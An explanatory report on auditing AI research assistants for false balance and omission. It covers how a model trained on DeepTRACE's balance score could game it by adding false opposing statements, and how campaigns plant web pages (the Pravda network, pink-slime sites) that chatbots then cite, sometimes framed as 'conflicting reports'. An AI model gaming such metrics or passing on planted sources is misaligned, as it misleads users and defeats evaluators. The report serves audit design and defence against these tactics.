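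DeepTRACE's measure of overconfidence has a similar flaw. An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and scores 5 out of 5 for confident language. If the accurate assistant states every settled finding with full confidence, 60% of its answers count as overconfident, but none do if it softens its wording enough to score 4. The rates of one-sided and overconfident answers can therefore differ widely. In Copilot's Think Deeper mode, 94.8% of answers were one-sided and none were overconfident.

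An auditor could fix much of this by scoring the two kinds of question separately. On the 40 open questions, the accurate and balanced assistants would both score 0% and the agreeable one 100%, as they should. On the 60 settled questions, the auditor would check only whether the answer gives the established finding without casting false doubt on it. The accurate assistant would pass all 60, the agreeable one 30 and the balanced one none. Someone would first have to decide which questions are settled, which would lead to disputes.

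### If a developer trains on the score

So far the score has only been used to describe the assistants. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues hope that DeepTRACE can guide the development of new research agents. A developer might do that by making the score part of a model's training reward. The model would then learn whatever change raises the score most easily.

The easiest way to improve the rating is to add one opposing sentence to every answer. If the agreeable assistant does this, its score falls from 100% to 0% and its rating goes from problematic to acceptable, even though every other sentence still argues for the user's side. In the earlier example of four studies on each side, a reader who saw only A's four studies was 98.8% sure of A. Adding one of B's studies lowers that to 96.4%, but the right figure is 50%.

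A developer would presumably reward accuracy as well. Suppose the reward for an answer is

accuracy + w × balance,

where accuracy is the share of statements that are true, balance is 1 if the answer passes DeepTRACE's rule and 0 if it fails, and w is the weight the developer gives to balance. On a settled question, an answer with n true statements and no opposition gets a reward of 1. If the model adds one false opposing statement, accuracy falls by 1/(n + 1) and balance rises from 0 to 1. The addition pays whenever w is greater than 1/(n + 1).

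For an answer with 30 true statements, that means any weight above 0.032. The threshold falls as answers get longer, because a single false statement added for balance lowers the score less. GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 statements per answer, and at that length a weight above 0.007 would be enough.

A stricter rule, which passes an answer only if at least a quarter of its statements are on each side, seems like an improvement at first. On a settled question, a model with 30 true statements would have to add ten false ones to pass, which would lower its accuracy from 1 to 0.75. With w set to 0.1, the reward for passing is too small to make up for that loss, so the model keeps its accurate answer. On an open question, there are true statements on both sides, so the model can pass without losing accuracy. A small weight would then produce balance only on open questions, where it is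 appropriate.

A model can present a false claim without making a false statement. "Some parents believe that vaccines caused their child's autism" is true, and a checker that examines each statement separately would accept ten sentences like it. The answer would pass the stricter rule and still create serious false balance. To prevent that, the accuracy score would have to reflect what the whole answer leads a reader to believe, which is much harder to automate.

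Audits with opposite aims could also give a model conflicting incentives. A model that learned to add an unproven treatment to each answer about cancer would score better under DeepTRACE's rule but worse with the raters in Tiller's study of medical chatbots, who looked for false balance.

A system can score perfectly on balance and still have serious faults. The later version of the paper adds ARI, another research mode from You.com, and none of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. ARI listed an average of 199 sources per answer, but only 39% of its citations pointed to a source that supported the statement, and 63% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. There is no indication that You.com trained ARI to pass a test like DeepTRACE's. Still, a buyer who looked only at one-sidedness would choose it over GPT-5's deep research mode, which had 12.5% unsupported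 statements and a citation accuracy of 79%.

### Raters who prefer neutral wording

Replacing the automated rule with human judgement may not remove the incentive, because people seem to like neutral answers. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States to rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that on 18 of the questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw it as stronger.

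When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. For example, a model from Alibaba had written that the United States should abolish the death penalty, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. In a neutral answer, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that states remain divided.

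The death penalty is largely a value question, so the neutral answer was also the better one under most of the rules that broadcasters and AI developers have written. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer false balance on settled questions. But the way the models achieved neutrality should concern developers. Their neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", which a model can use in an answer about anything. A reward model trained on these ratings might learn to favour those words even in answers to settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

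Whether that would happen depends partly on how people react to plain statements of fact. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to study questions on which the facts are clear, and that people might perceive even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as biased. If they do, human raters would mark down the accurate assistant for its tone, whereas DeepTRACE marks it down for lacking an opposing statement. Hall also warned that what users consider neutral may be wrong, and that neutrality is "not a panacea".

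Training on human approval could therefore encourage both errors that an audit for one-sidedness is meant to catch. Nakano and colleagues worried that judges who want to be convinced would reward cherry-picked references. Judges who want to feel that an answer is fair may instead reward opposing views that the evidence doesn't justify. These pressures may not cancel out, because they may affect different questions. A model could learn to omit counterevidence when the user seems to want a firm answer and to add an opposing side whenever the topic sounds political.

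### Scoring balance and accuracy separately

An auditor can see such trade-offs more easily by scoring accuracy separately. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, which tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025. They chose 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, including elections in Egypt, the caste system in India and Britain's National Health Service. For each topic, one group of experts wrote or checked a one-paragraph summary. A different group used the summaries for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

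Their definition of balance avoids DeepTRACE's main problem. A balanced answer includes the "relevant" sides, people and aspects of a topic and treats them fairly, so an expert can decide that a discredited claim isn't a relevant side. An accurate answer to a settled question could get 5 for both factuality and balance. An answer that treated the discredited claim as a serious possibility would lose points for factuality, however even-handed it sounded.

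The separate scores also showed omissions in neutrally worded answers. In France, the chatbots scored well on neutrality and tone but averaged only 3.50 on balance. Their answers about secularism mentioned debates over headscarves but often omitted the laws central to those debates, such as the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. Answers about Romania's health system described its low funding and staff shortages but mostly left out the hospital fires and infection scandals that have damaged public trust.

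DeepTRACE's rule could easily miss these gaps, and so could people who judge an answer by how neutral it sounds. An answer about French secularism might include one sentence from supporters and one from critics but leave out every relevant law. The experts noticed the gaps because they knew what a good account of the subject should contain.

This kind of knowledge is expensive, since an auditor needs specialists for every country and topic, while DeepTRACE's labelling model can process thousands of answers. Relying on specialists also makes the scores more subjective. Dragomir and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might have judged neutrality or balance differently, especially on topics such as secularism and caste. They chose the topics for their political importance, so the results don't show how the chatbots would handle settled scientific questions.

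The study's overall score brings back part of the problem because it averages the four separate scores. Suppose one answer politely presents a discredited claim as a live possibility and gets 5 for neutrality, 2 for factuality, 4 for balance and 5 for tone. Another bluntly states the truth and gets 3, 5, 4 and 3. The misleading answer averages 4.0 and the accurate one 3.75, because high scores for neutrality and tone offset the low score for factuality. An auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum factuality score, such as 4, and failing any answer below it before looking at the other scores.

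## Manufactured controversy and the audits it can exploit

An audit that rewards opposing statements helps anyone who wants a settled finding to look disputed. They only need to publish enough material for an assistant to cite and an auditor to count, even if they lose the argument.

A manufactured controversy is an apparent disagreement that someone creates on purpose, without the evidence that would support a real one. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (Ceccarelli, 2010) compares three campaigns that scholars have described this way, over global warming, the cause of AIDS and the teaching of evolution. Some campaigners want to delay a policy, such as limits on carbon emissions, while others want to introduce one, such as a rule that schools teach alternatives to evolution.

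In all three cases, campaigners relied on the expectation in journalism, politics, law and education that both sides of a dispute will get a hearing. Because of this expectation, scientists look dogmatic if they refuse to debate, but if they accept, the public may conclude that the two sides are equally strong.

### Telling it apart from honest dissent

The definition depends on purpose, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* acknowledges that intentions are difficult to establish, though internal documents sometimes reveal them. An auditor usually has no such documents and has to rely on what is visible from outside.

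| Sign | What an auditor can check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsorship | Funding declarations, site registrations, company records | The author forgot to declare a grant |
| Copied content | Whether separate sites carry the same text or rest on the same study | News sites reprint agency stories |
| No response to refutation | Whether promoters correct, defend or drop a claim after a specific rebuttal | They haven't seen the rebuttal |

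No single sign is proof, but honest dissenters rarely show all three. Warren and Marshall, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, signed their work, had their own data and answered doubts with new experiments.

Ceccarelli mentions inconsistency as another clue. Before Thabo Mbeki became president of South Africa, he argued that even unproven drugs should go to AIDS patients. As president, he refused to distribute HIV drugs because of scientific "uncertainty".

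### When the label is wrong

Scientists can also use the label to dismiss real critics. In 2017 the biologists Ricciardi and Ryan listed 77 articles, books and other works as examples of "invasive species denialism", meaning the rejection of well-supported facts about the harm introduced species do. Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, checked the 75 in English. Munro, who had no stake in the debate, read them all and found none that denied a scientific fact. Only five contained passages that might fit any of the usual criteria for denialism.

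Most of the critics were arguing about values, such as which changes to an ecosystem count as harm. Munro and colleagues asked for the notes behind the original list, but Ricciardi declined to share them. In *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, critics of the field were still rejecting the charge of denialism.

Munro and colleagues concede that judging a text for denialism is highly subjective, and their own check relied on one reader. But they published their reasons for each decision so that others could disagree. An auditor who removes sources from a pool as manufactured should also publish the reasons for each removal.

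### The tobacco companies' research committee

The best-documented manufactured controversy is over smoking. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, ran an article linking cigarettes to cancer. The next year, doctors reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little.

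*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to divide the companies' strategy into two parts. The first was selective sharing, or publicising independent research that suited them. In 1954 the committee sent a pamphlet of such research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The second was biased production, in which the industry funded its own research and published only the results it liked.

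The tobacco companies' own scientists had already linked smoking to health risks. In a 1969 internal memo, the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product" and called doubt a means of "establishing a controversy".

A reader checking the outside signs would have caught only part of this. The committee's name showed who sponsored it, but many of the studies it promoted were original work by independent scientists. For example, it supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His finding was correct, but it helped the companies by giving them another cause of lung cancer to talk about. The documents that revealed the companies' purpose became public through lawsuits in the 1990s, about forty years after the campaign began.

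### Misleading people with real results

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test whether such a campaign could work without any false data. In the model, people choose between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a new one. In one version, the new treatment works 55% of the time, but people know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%.

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
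2. In every round, the scientists who favour the new treatment try it on ten patients. Those who favour the old one produce no evidence about the new one.
3. Scientists share results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment and do no research. They update in the same way on results from the scientists they listen to.
5. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and sends policymakers only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked.

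Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though every result they saw was real.

A calculation with 20 scientists shows why. Each success multiplies the odds on the new treatment by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it multiplies the odds by 1.22. But by chance, 26% of studies have more failures than successes. If all 20 scientists test the new treatment, the propagandist gets about 5.2 such studies per round, and on average each one divides the odds by 1.84. For a policymaker who listens to k scientists, a typical round therefore multiplies the odds by about

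1.22^k / 1.84^5.2.

With two scientists, the odds fall to a sixteenth of what they were, and with ten they fall to about a third. A policymaker who listens to all 20 learns the truth, but the odds only slightly more than double each round, instead of rising 55-fold as they would have without the propagandist.

Even that policymaker is slowed down because the misleading studies count twice, once from the scientists and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues stopped the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policymakers who listened to many scientists.

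Larger studies also help. With 100 patients instead of ten, only about 13% of studies would mislead, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding more scientists may not help, because a policymaker who still listens to the same few gains nothing, while the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

A company that does its own research should do the opposite and run the smallest studies it can. If it can afford 1,000 patients, it could treat each as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so failures.

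The model's policymakers naively treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. A model also can't prove why tobacco regulation was delayed, since smoking's place in American culture and the industry's political donations may also have contributed. Weatherall and colleagues argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think the strategy mattered.

### Reporting one study from each side

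From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to demand airtime for favourable research.

To study the effect, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who supplies all of the policymakers' information. In each round, the journalist passes on one result for each treatment. The researchers compared this journalist with one who reports two randomly chosen results and another who reports everything. Balanced reporting never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate on average, and in many settings it made them much less accurate. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but slowly.

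Balanced reporting moves policymakers towards the better treatment only because studies that favour it tend to be more decisive. With the same settings as before, a study that favours the new treatment averages 6.8 successes in ten, while one that favours the old averages 3.5. A balanced pair therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.11, compared with 1.49 for two random studies. A policymaker who starts out 25% sure of the new treatment would need about 54 rounds of balanced reporting to become 99% sure, compared with about 14 rounds of random pairs or two of full reporting.

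If the journalist reported only which treatment each study favoured, without the number of successes, the two studies would cancel out exactly and the policymaker would never learn anything. An audit that records only the stance of each citation discards the same information.

### Fifteen planted pages

A campaign can also target the audit itself. Suppose a pool has 70 pages for claim A and ten for claim B, and an assistant cites ten pages for A and none for B. If the auditor uses the number of sources as the reference, A's share is 87.5%. The probability that all ten citations are for A is then 0.875^10, or about 0.26, which is high enough for the answer to pass.

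Someone then publishes 15 more pages for B that copy the existing ten. A's share falls to 70/95, or 74%, and the probability falls to 0.047. The same answer now fails, even though the copies add no new evidence about A or B and the assistant hasn't changed.

The developer could most easily fix this by having the assistant cite one of the planted pages, since nine citations for A and one for B would pass (0.22). With 36 planted pages, that answer would fail too. An auditor can also overreact by dismissing all the B pages as manufactured, including the ten original ones. A's share then becomes 100%, and an answer that cites a single honest critic fails.

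An audit that expects an equal split is even easier to exploit, because ten citations that all support A already fail it before anyone plants anything. A campaign only has to make sure that there is something on its side to cite. Changing the other two references takes different material.

| Planted material | Weight of evidence | Expert consensus | Cost to the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied pages | No change, if the auditor spots the copies | No change | Very low |
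| A selection of real studies | Moves if the auditor misses the other studies | Moves only if experts are misled too | Low |
| A fabricated study | Moves until someone detects the fraud | Moves if experts believe it | Higher, with a risk of exposure |
| A petition | No change | Moves only if the auditor counts signatures instead of polling | Low |
| A rewritten official page | No change | Moves if the auditor treats the page as expert opinion | Control of an agency |

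In the earlier example of six studies for A and two for B, one fabricated study for B would lower the belief in A that looks correct from 98.8% to 96.4%, and four would make the question look open. Expert consensus is harder to change. If 388 of 400 surveyed experts accept A, the campaign would have to change the minds of 92 of them before ten citations for A failed an audit against that survey.

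### Fabricated studies and paper mills

Fabricated studies have changed which side the medical evidence appeared to favor. The 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism described only 12 children. The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that its lead author, Andrew Wakefield, had received more than £400,000 in undisclosed payments from lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers, and that the paper had misreported the children's histories. The journal retracted it in 2010, but Wakefield never accepted the findings against him.

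Fraud can mislead specialists as well. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a meta-analysis found that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin substantially reduced deaths. In 2021, the website hosting one of the most favourable trials, from Egypt, withdrew it because its data were so irregular. When the reviewers excluded the potentially fraudulent and other unreliable trials, the survival benefit disappeared. An auditor using the first meta-analysis as the reference would have penalised answers that doubted the drug.

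Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless research papers, produce such material in bulk. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals.

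Most customers of paper mills want a longer list of publications and don't care which side of a dispute a paper supports, so this isn't usually manufactured controversy. But a campaign could buy from the same suppliers, and the possibility weakens honest work too. Suppose an honest study favours the true claim with probability 3/4, but one study in five is a fake that supports B whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio of a study for B is then

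(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 2,

instead of 3. If an auditor can't tell which studies are fake, an honest study for B also loses some of its weight. Checking each paper against a database of retractions is a cheap first step, but it misses the fakes that nobody has caught yet.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites, is the largest known attempt to influence chatbots with copied pages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites publish nothing original and copy sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, which spread just 207 false claims. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, as The Decoder reported, so human readers were probably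 not the main target.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. Researchers call the suspected tactic LLM grooming, which means filling the web with falsehoods so that language models will pick them up in training or through search.

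Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 questions to four chatbots and repeated each one to allow for randomness. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard defends its leading questions as realistic, since some users look for support for what they already believe.

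Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 responded to NewsGuard's narrow questions and the other 20 to questions about very specific claims that Pravda sites had carried and mainstream outlets had not. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else, which is known as a data void. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

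That is good evidence against a general takeover of chatbots, but weaker evidence against manipulation. A sensible propagandist would target topics that reliable outlets don't cover, because planted pages are most effective there. In the pool of 80 pages, 15 planted ones raised B's share from 12.5% to 26%. If the pool held only one honest page, supporting A, the same 15 would raise B's share from 0% to 94%. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void deliberately.

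They also found that in 30 of the 34 answers, the chatbot cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim. A third of those 30 answers presented Pravda as one source among "conflicting reports". This is false balance, and it would pass an audit that checks only whether both sides appear.

Chatbots did better in a later test with newer falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026, half of them worded as if the false story were true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Claude's answers included state-aligned sources more often when they failed to debunk a story. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable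 ones were scarce. This finding supports the data-void explanation but doesn't rule out that somebody planted the questionable sources.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Domestic campaigns have used similar methods in American elections. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots used "pink slime" sites, partisan websites made to look like independent local news. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and based their questions on candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan.

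The analysts built the questions from the sites' own coverage, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that the company sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The analysts suggested that this gap may have more to do with how often left-leaning sites publish than with bias in the chatbots. An auditor who compared citations with the number of available pages would accept that explanation as an excuse for the gap.

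NPR found a similar problem in its own test. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a Michigan candidate's plan on affordability and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published only 16 stories, all about that candidate. The Beacon belongs to a group of 37 sites whose operators NPR couldn't identify. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting it.

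Campaigns can influence chatbots without such deception. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri who posted questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. Chatbots later included the information in their answers. Lloyd and the Beacon's operators both wrote for chatbots, but anyone who followed a link to Lloyd's page could see that it was his.

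Manufacturing controversy can also be very cheap. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) profiles the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI agents. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. The Ballot Brief is not a partisan front, but someone who wanted to run one could presumably use the same tools.

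### The Department of Energy's climate report

The signs are harder to apply to a report that the US Department of Energy published in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five researchers critical of mainstream climate science (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer) to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe. The Environmental Protection Agency cited their work the day the report came out, when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

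In September more than 85 climate scientists published a reply of over 400 pages. They accused the five of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting the research they cited, and called the report unfit to inform policy.

The department put its name on the report and the authors signed it, so the sponsorship was open. But the authors had worked in private until publication, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. The report repeated arguments that its authors had made before, but it was not a copy. The department's handling of criticism was mixed. It invited public comments, which a campaign that feared criticism might have avoided, but it dissolved the authors' group in September, before they had published a full response.

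The report is not a clear case of manufactured controversy by these signs, but an auditor can check the accusation of cherry-picking claim by claim without settling that question. For example, the report emphasises that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, which is true. To test whether that emphasis misleads, an auditor would collect the studies on how American crops respond to carbon dioxide, heat and drought together, and compare their findings with the impression the report gives. As the tobacco model shows, accurate findings can lead readers to the wrong conclusion even if the people who selected them were sincere.

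Counting authors is a poor way to measure expert opinion. The report had five authors and the reply had 85, which would put agreement with the reply at 94%, but Wright picked the five and the 85 volunteered, so neither group is a representative sample of climate scientists. Counting documents is worse, because one report and one reply would look like an even split.

If a user asks whether greenhouse gases are warming the planet, an assistant can leave the report out, since its authors don't dispute this. If the user asks why the US government proposed to withdraw the 2009 finding, leaving it out would be selective omission. The answer should say who commissioned the report, what it argued and how the other scientists replied. It should also say that surveys and international assessments indicate that most specialists agree with the reply.

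## Tests for omission that do not reward balance

An auditor can look for missing evidence without rewarding an answer just for including both sides. One way is to change something, such as the wording of the question or the evidence the reader sees, and check whether the result changes.

### Asking in both directions

The reversal test shows whether a question's wording decides which evidence an assistant cites. The auditor takes four steps:

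1. Write the question in two opposite forms, such as "Is coffee good for the heart?" and "Is coffee bad for the heart?"
2. Put each form to the assistant five times on the same day, starting a new session each time.
3. Trace the citations to the underlying studies and label each study's stance towards one fixed claim, such as "coffee is good for the heart".
4. Compare the share of supporting studies in the two sets of answers.

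The claim in step 3 has to stay fixed. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues label statements by whether they agree with the question's slant, so reversing the question would flip the label on the same statement.

The repeats show how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose all five answers to the "good" question cite a larger share of supporting studies than any answer to the "bad" one. There are 252 ways to divide ten answers into two groups of five. If wording made no difference, each would be equally likely, so the probability of this result would be 1/252, or about 0.004. The calculation compares whole answers, so it doesn't assume that the citations within an answer are independent.

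The test needs no reference distribution because both forms of the question call for the same evidence. If the cited evidence changes between them, at least one set of answers has the wrong selection, whatever the right one is. Questions that begin "Why should we" are less suitable because the user may want arguments for one side, but the test would still have caught the opposite answers about bottled water.

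An assistant passes if it omits the same evidence both times, or if it always cites two studies on each side of a settled question. It also passes if it cites the same studies but draws opposite conclusions from them, unless the auditor also compares the conclusions. A developer could game the test by storing one list of sources for each topic. An assistant that rewrites every question in neutral form before searching would also pass, but that is a real improvement because it removes the influence of the wording.

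### Adding the strongest missing evidence

An auditor can test whether an omission matters by supplying the missing evidence. A competent judge reads the answer and records a conclusion and a probability. A searcher then has a fixed time to find the strongest item that the answer left out. The judge reads that item and records both again. The omission is material if the conclusion changes or the probability moves by more than a margin set in advance, such as five percentage points.

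In the earlier example of a blood pressure drug, one large trial suggested that the drug works and two small trials suggested that it doesn't. Suppose an answer cites only the small trials. A judge who started at even odds would put the probability that the drug works at 12%. If the searcher then produces the large trial, the judge raises it to 88%, so the omission is material.

Now suppose that the answer cites all three trials and the searcher finds only a tiny pilot study, which found no effect, with a standard error of 8 points. By the formula used for the other trials, this result multiplies the odds by e^(−0.125), or 0.88, and the judge's probability falls from 88.1% to 86.7%. The answer left out a study that counts against its conclusion, but it passes because the study changes the probability so little.

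A searcher who stops after one item can miss a serious omission. Suppose four studies support A, four support B, and the answer cites only the four for A. Adding the first of B's studies lowers the judge's confidence in A by only about two points, which is within the margin, but adding all four lowers it from 98.8% to 50%. The searcher should therefore keep looking until time runs out.

An auditor who added only opposing evidence would be cherry-picking. When six studies favour A and two favour B, an answer that cites four for A and none for B leaves the reader with the right belief, as calculated earlier. Adding only B's two studies would make that answer look misleading, but adding A's other two as well brings the judge back to the right figure. The verdict should therefore depend on what the judge believes after seeing everything the searcher found on both sides.

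Judges may also change their minds simply because someone shows them an item and implies that it matters. An auditor can measure this by giving some judges an item that only repeats evidence already in the answer.

The test can't detect omissions that the searcher doesn't find, and it is expensive because it requires specialists' time. An assistant could game it by citing everything, which leaves the searcher nothing to add. To counter this, the auditor can limit the judge to the time an ordinary user would spend on the answer, and let the searcher choose items that the answer cites but doesn't explain.

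### Software that looks for half-truths

Researchers have automated parts of this test for political claims and news. They call a claim a half-truth if it is accurate but misleads by leaving something out. Early systems could barely detect half-truths. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports near-zero scores for recognising claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Such claims made up less than 7% of the system's training examples.

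*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) came closer with a system called TRACER. TRACER separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it omits, and infers the message the claim implies. It then identifies assumptions behind that message and, for each one, asks a language model whether the message would still be plausible if that assumption were false. Finally, it looks for omitted evidence that bears on the important assumptions.

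In one example, a politician claims that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in 50 years and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is correct. TRACER changes its verdict from "true" to "half-true" because the claim omits two facts: most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged workers were no longer counted. A third omitted fact, that hospitality and retail grew strongly, does not affect the verdict.

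The researchers tested TRACER on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Adding it to an existing fact-checking method raised the share of half-truths found from 38% to 67%. But 45% of the claims the combined system labelled half-true had a different PolitiFact rating. Without the step that checks whether an omission undermines the message, the system found about as many half-truths but raised more false alarms.

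TRACER worked from PolitiFact's own articles, so a journalist had already found the missing facts. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested RADAR, a system with the harder task of working from 20 passages returned by a search. In RADAR, one model builds the best case for the claim, another looks for missing or selectively presented context, and a third gives the verdict.

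RADAR's accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 63.0% for a system that assigns one model to argue for the claim and another to argue against it. But 1,501 of the 2,000 test claims were false, so a program that called everything false would be right 75% of the time, only slightly less often than RADAR. Macro-F1 is a better measure because it scores each verdict separately for missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores. RADAR scored 63.3 out of 100 and the for-and-against system 50.9, while always answering "false" would score about 29.

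RADAR's advantage probably comes partly from what the second model looks for. One example is the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his Olympic medal for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, but the claim implies that he was responding to the 2022 war. When one model argued for the claim and another against it, the judge called it true because the sale had happened, but with RADAR's roles the judge called it half-true. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an omission, because an accurate claim can mislead even when nothing in it can be directly contradicted.

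RADAR also downgraded some true claims over minor points. If an auditor used it to score assistants, developers would have a reason to add trivial qualifications to every answer.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) looks for omissions by comparing a news item with other coverage. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) states the missing fact in words, which could make a flag easier for a person to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source document and checks whether a model's summary changes. If it doesn't, the summary probably omits that fact. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones in four open models, although the source's wording also affected the result. An auditor could use it on uploaded documents but not on a live web search.

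Models still struggle to explain omissions. *RCMN* (2026) gave models a message and some context, and found that they were less reliable at identifying how the message misled when the answer depended on information the message left out.

An outside test also cannot easily show that an omission was deliberate. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of what would have changed an automated decision. Even with good access to the process, cherry-picked explanations could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. An auditor of citations can judge an omission's effect on the reader more reliably than the motive behind it.

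### Questions with known answers

If a test set contains mostly one kind of question, an assistant that always does the same thing can get a misleadingly high score, just as a program that always answered "false" would on RADAR's test claims. An auditor can prevent this by using questions that specialists have already classified as settled or open and scoring the two groups separately, as suggested for DeepTRACE.

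On open questions, an answer passes only if it includes the strongest evidence on each side and indicates how strong that evidence is, which is a stricter standard than DeepTRACE's. Specialists list the required evidence before anyone sees the assistant's answers. If the auditor needs a single score, it should be the lower of the two pass rates.

| Assistant | Settled questions passed | Open questions passed | Lower rate |
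|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always gives two equal sides | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agrees with the question's slant | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always gives one side, correctly when there is a correct one | 100% | 0% | 0% |

An average of the two rates would give the second and fourth assistants 50% each. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) scored AI judges with macro-F1 for a similar reason, since plain accuracy could reward a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict.

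Each kind of question can involve both errors. An answer about the measles vaccine can leave out its side effects, and an answer to an open question can make five studies against three look like an even split. The specialists' lists should cover these cases too. A set of only 50 questions also leaves a lot of uncertainty, because an assistant that fails about 6% of similar questions would still pass all 50 about one time in 20.

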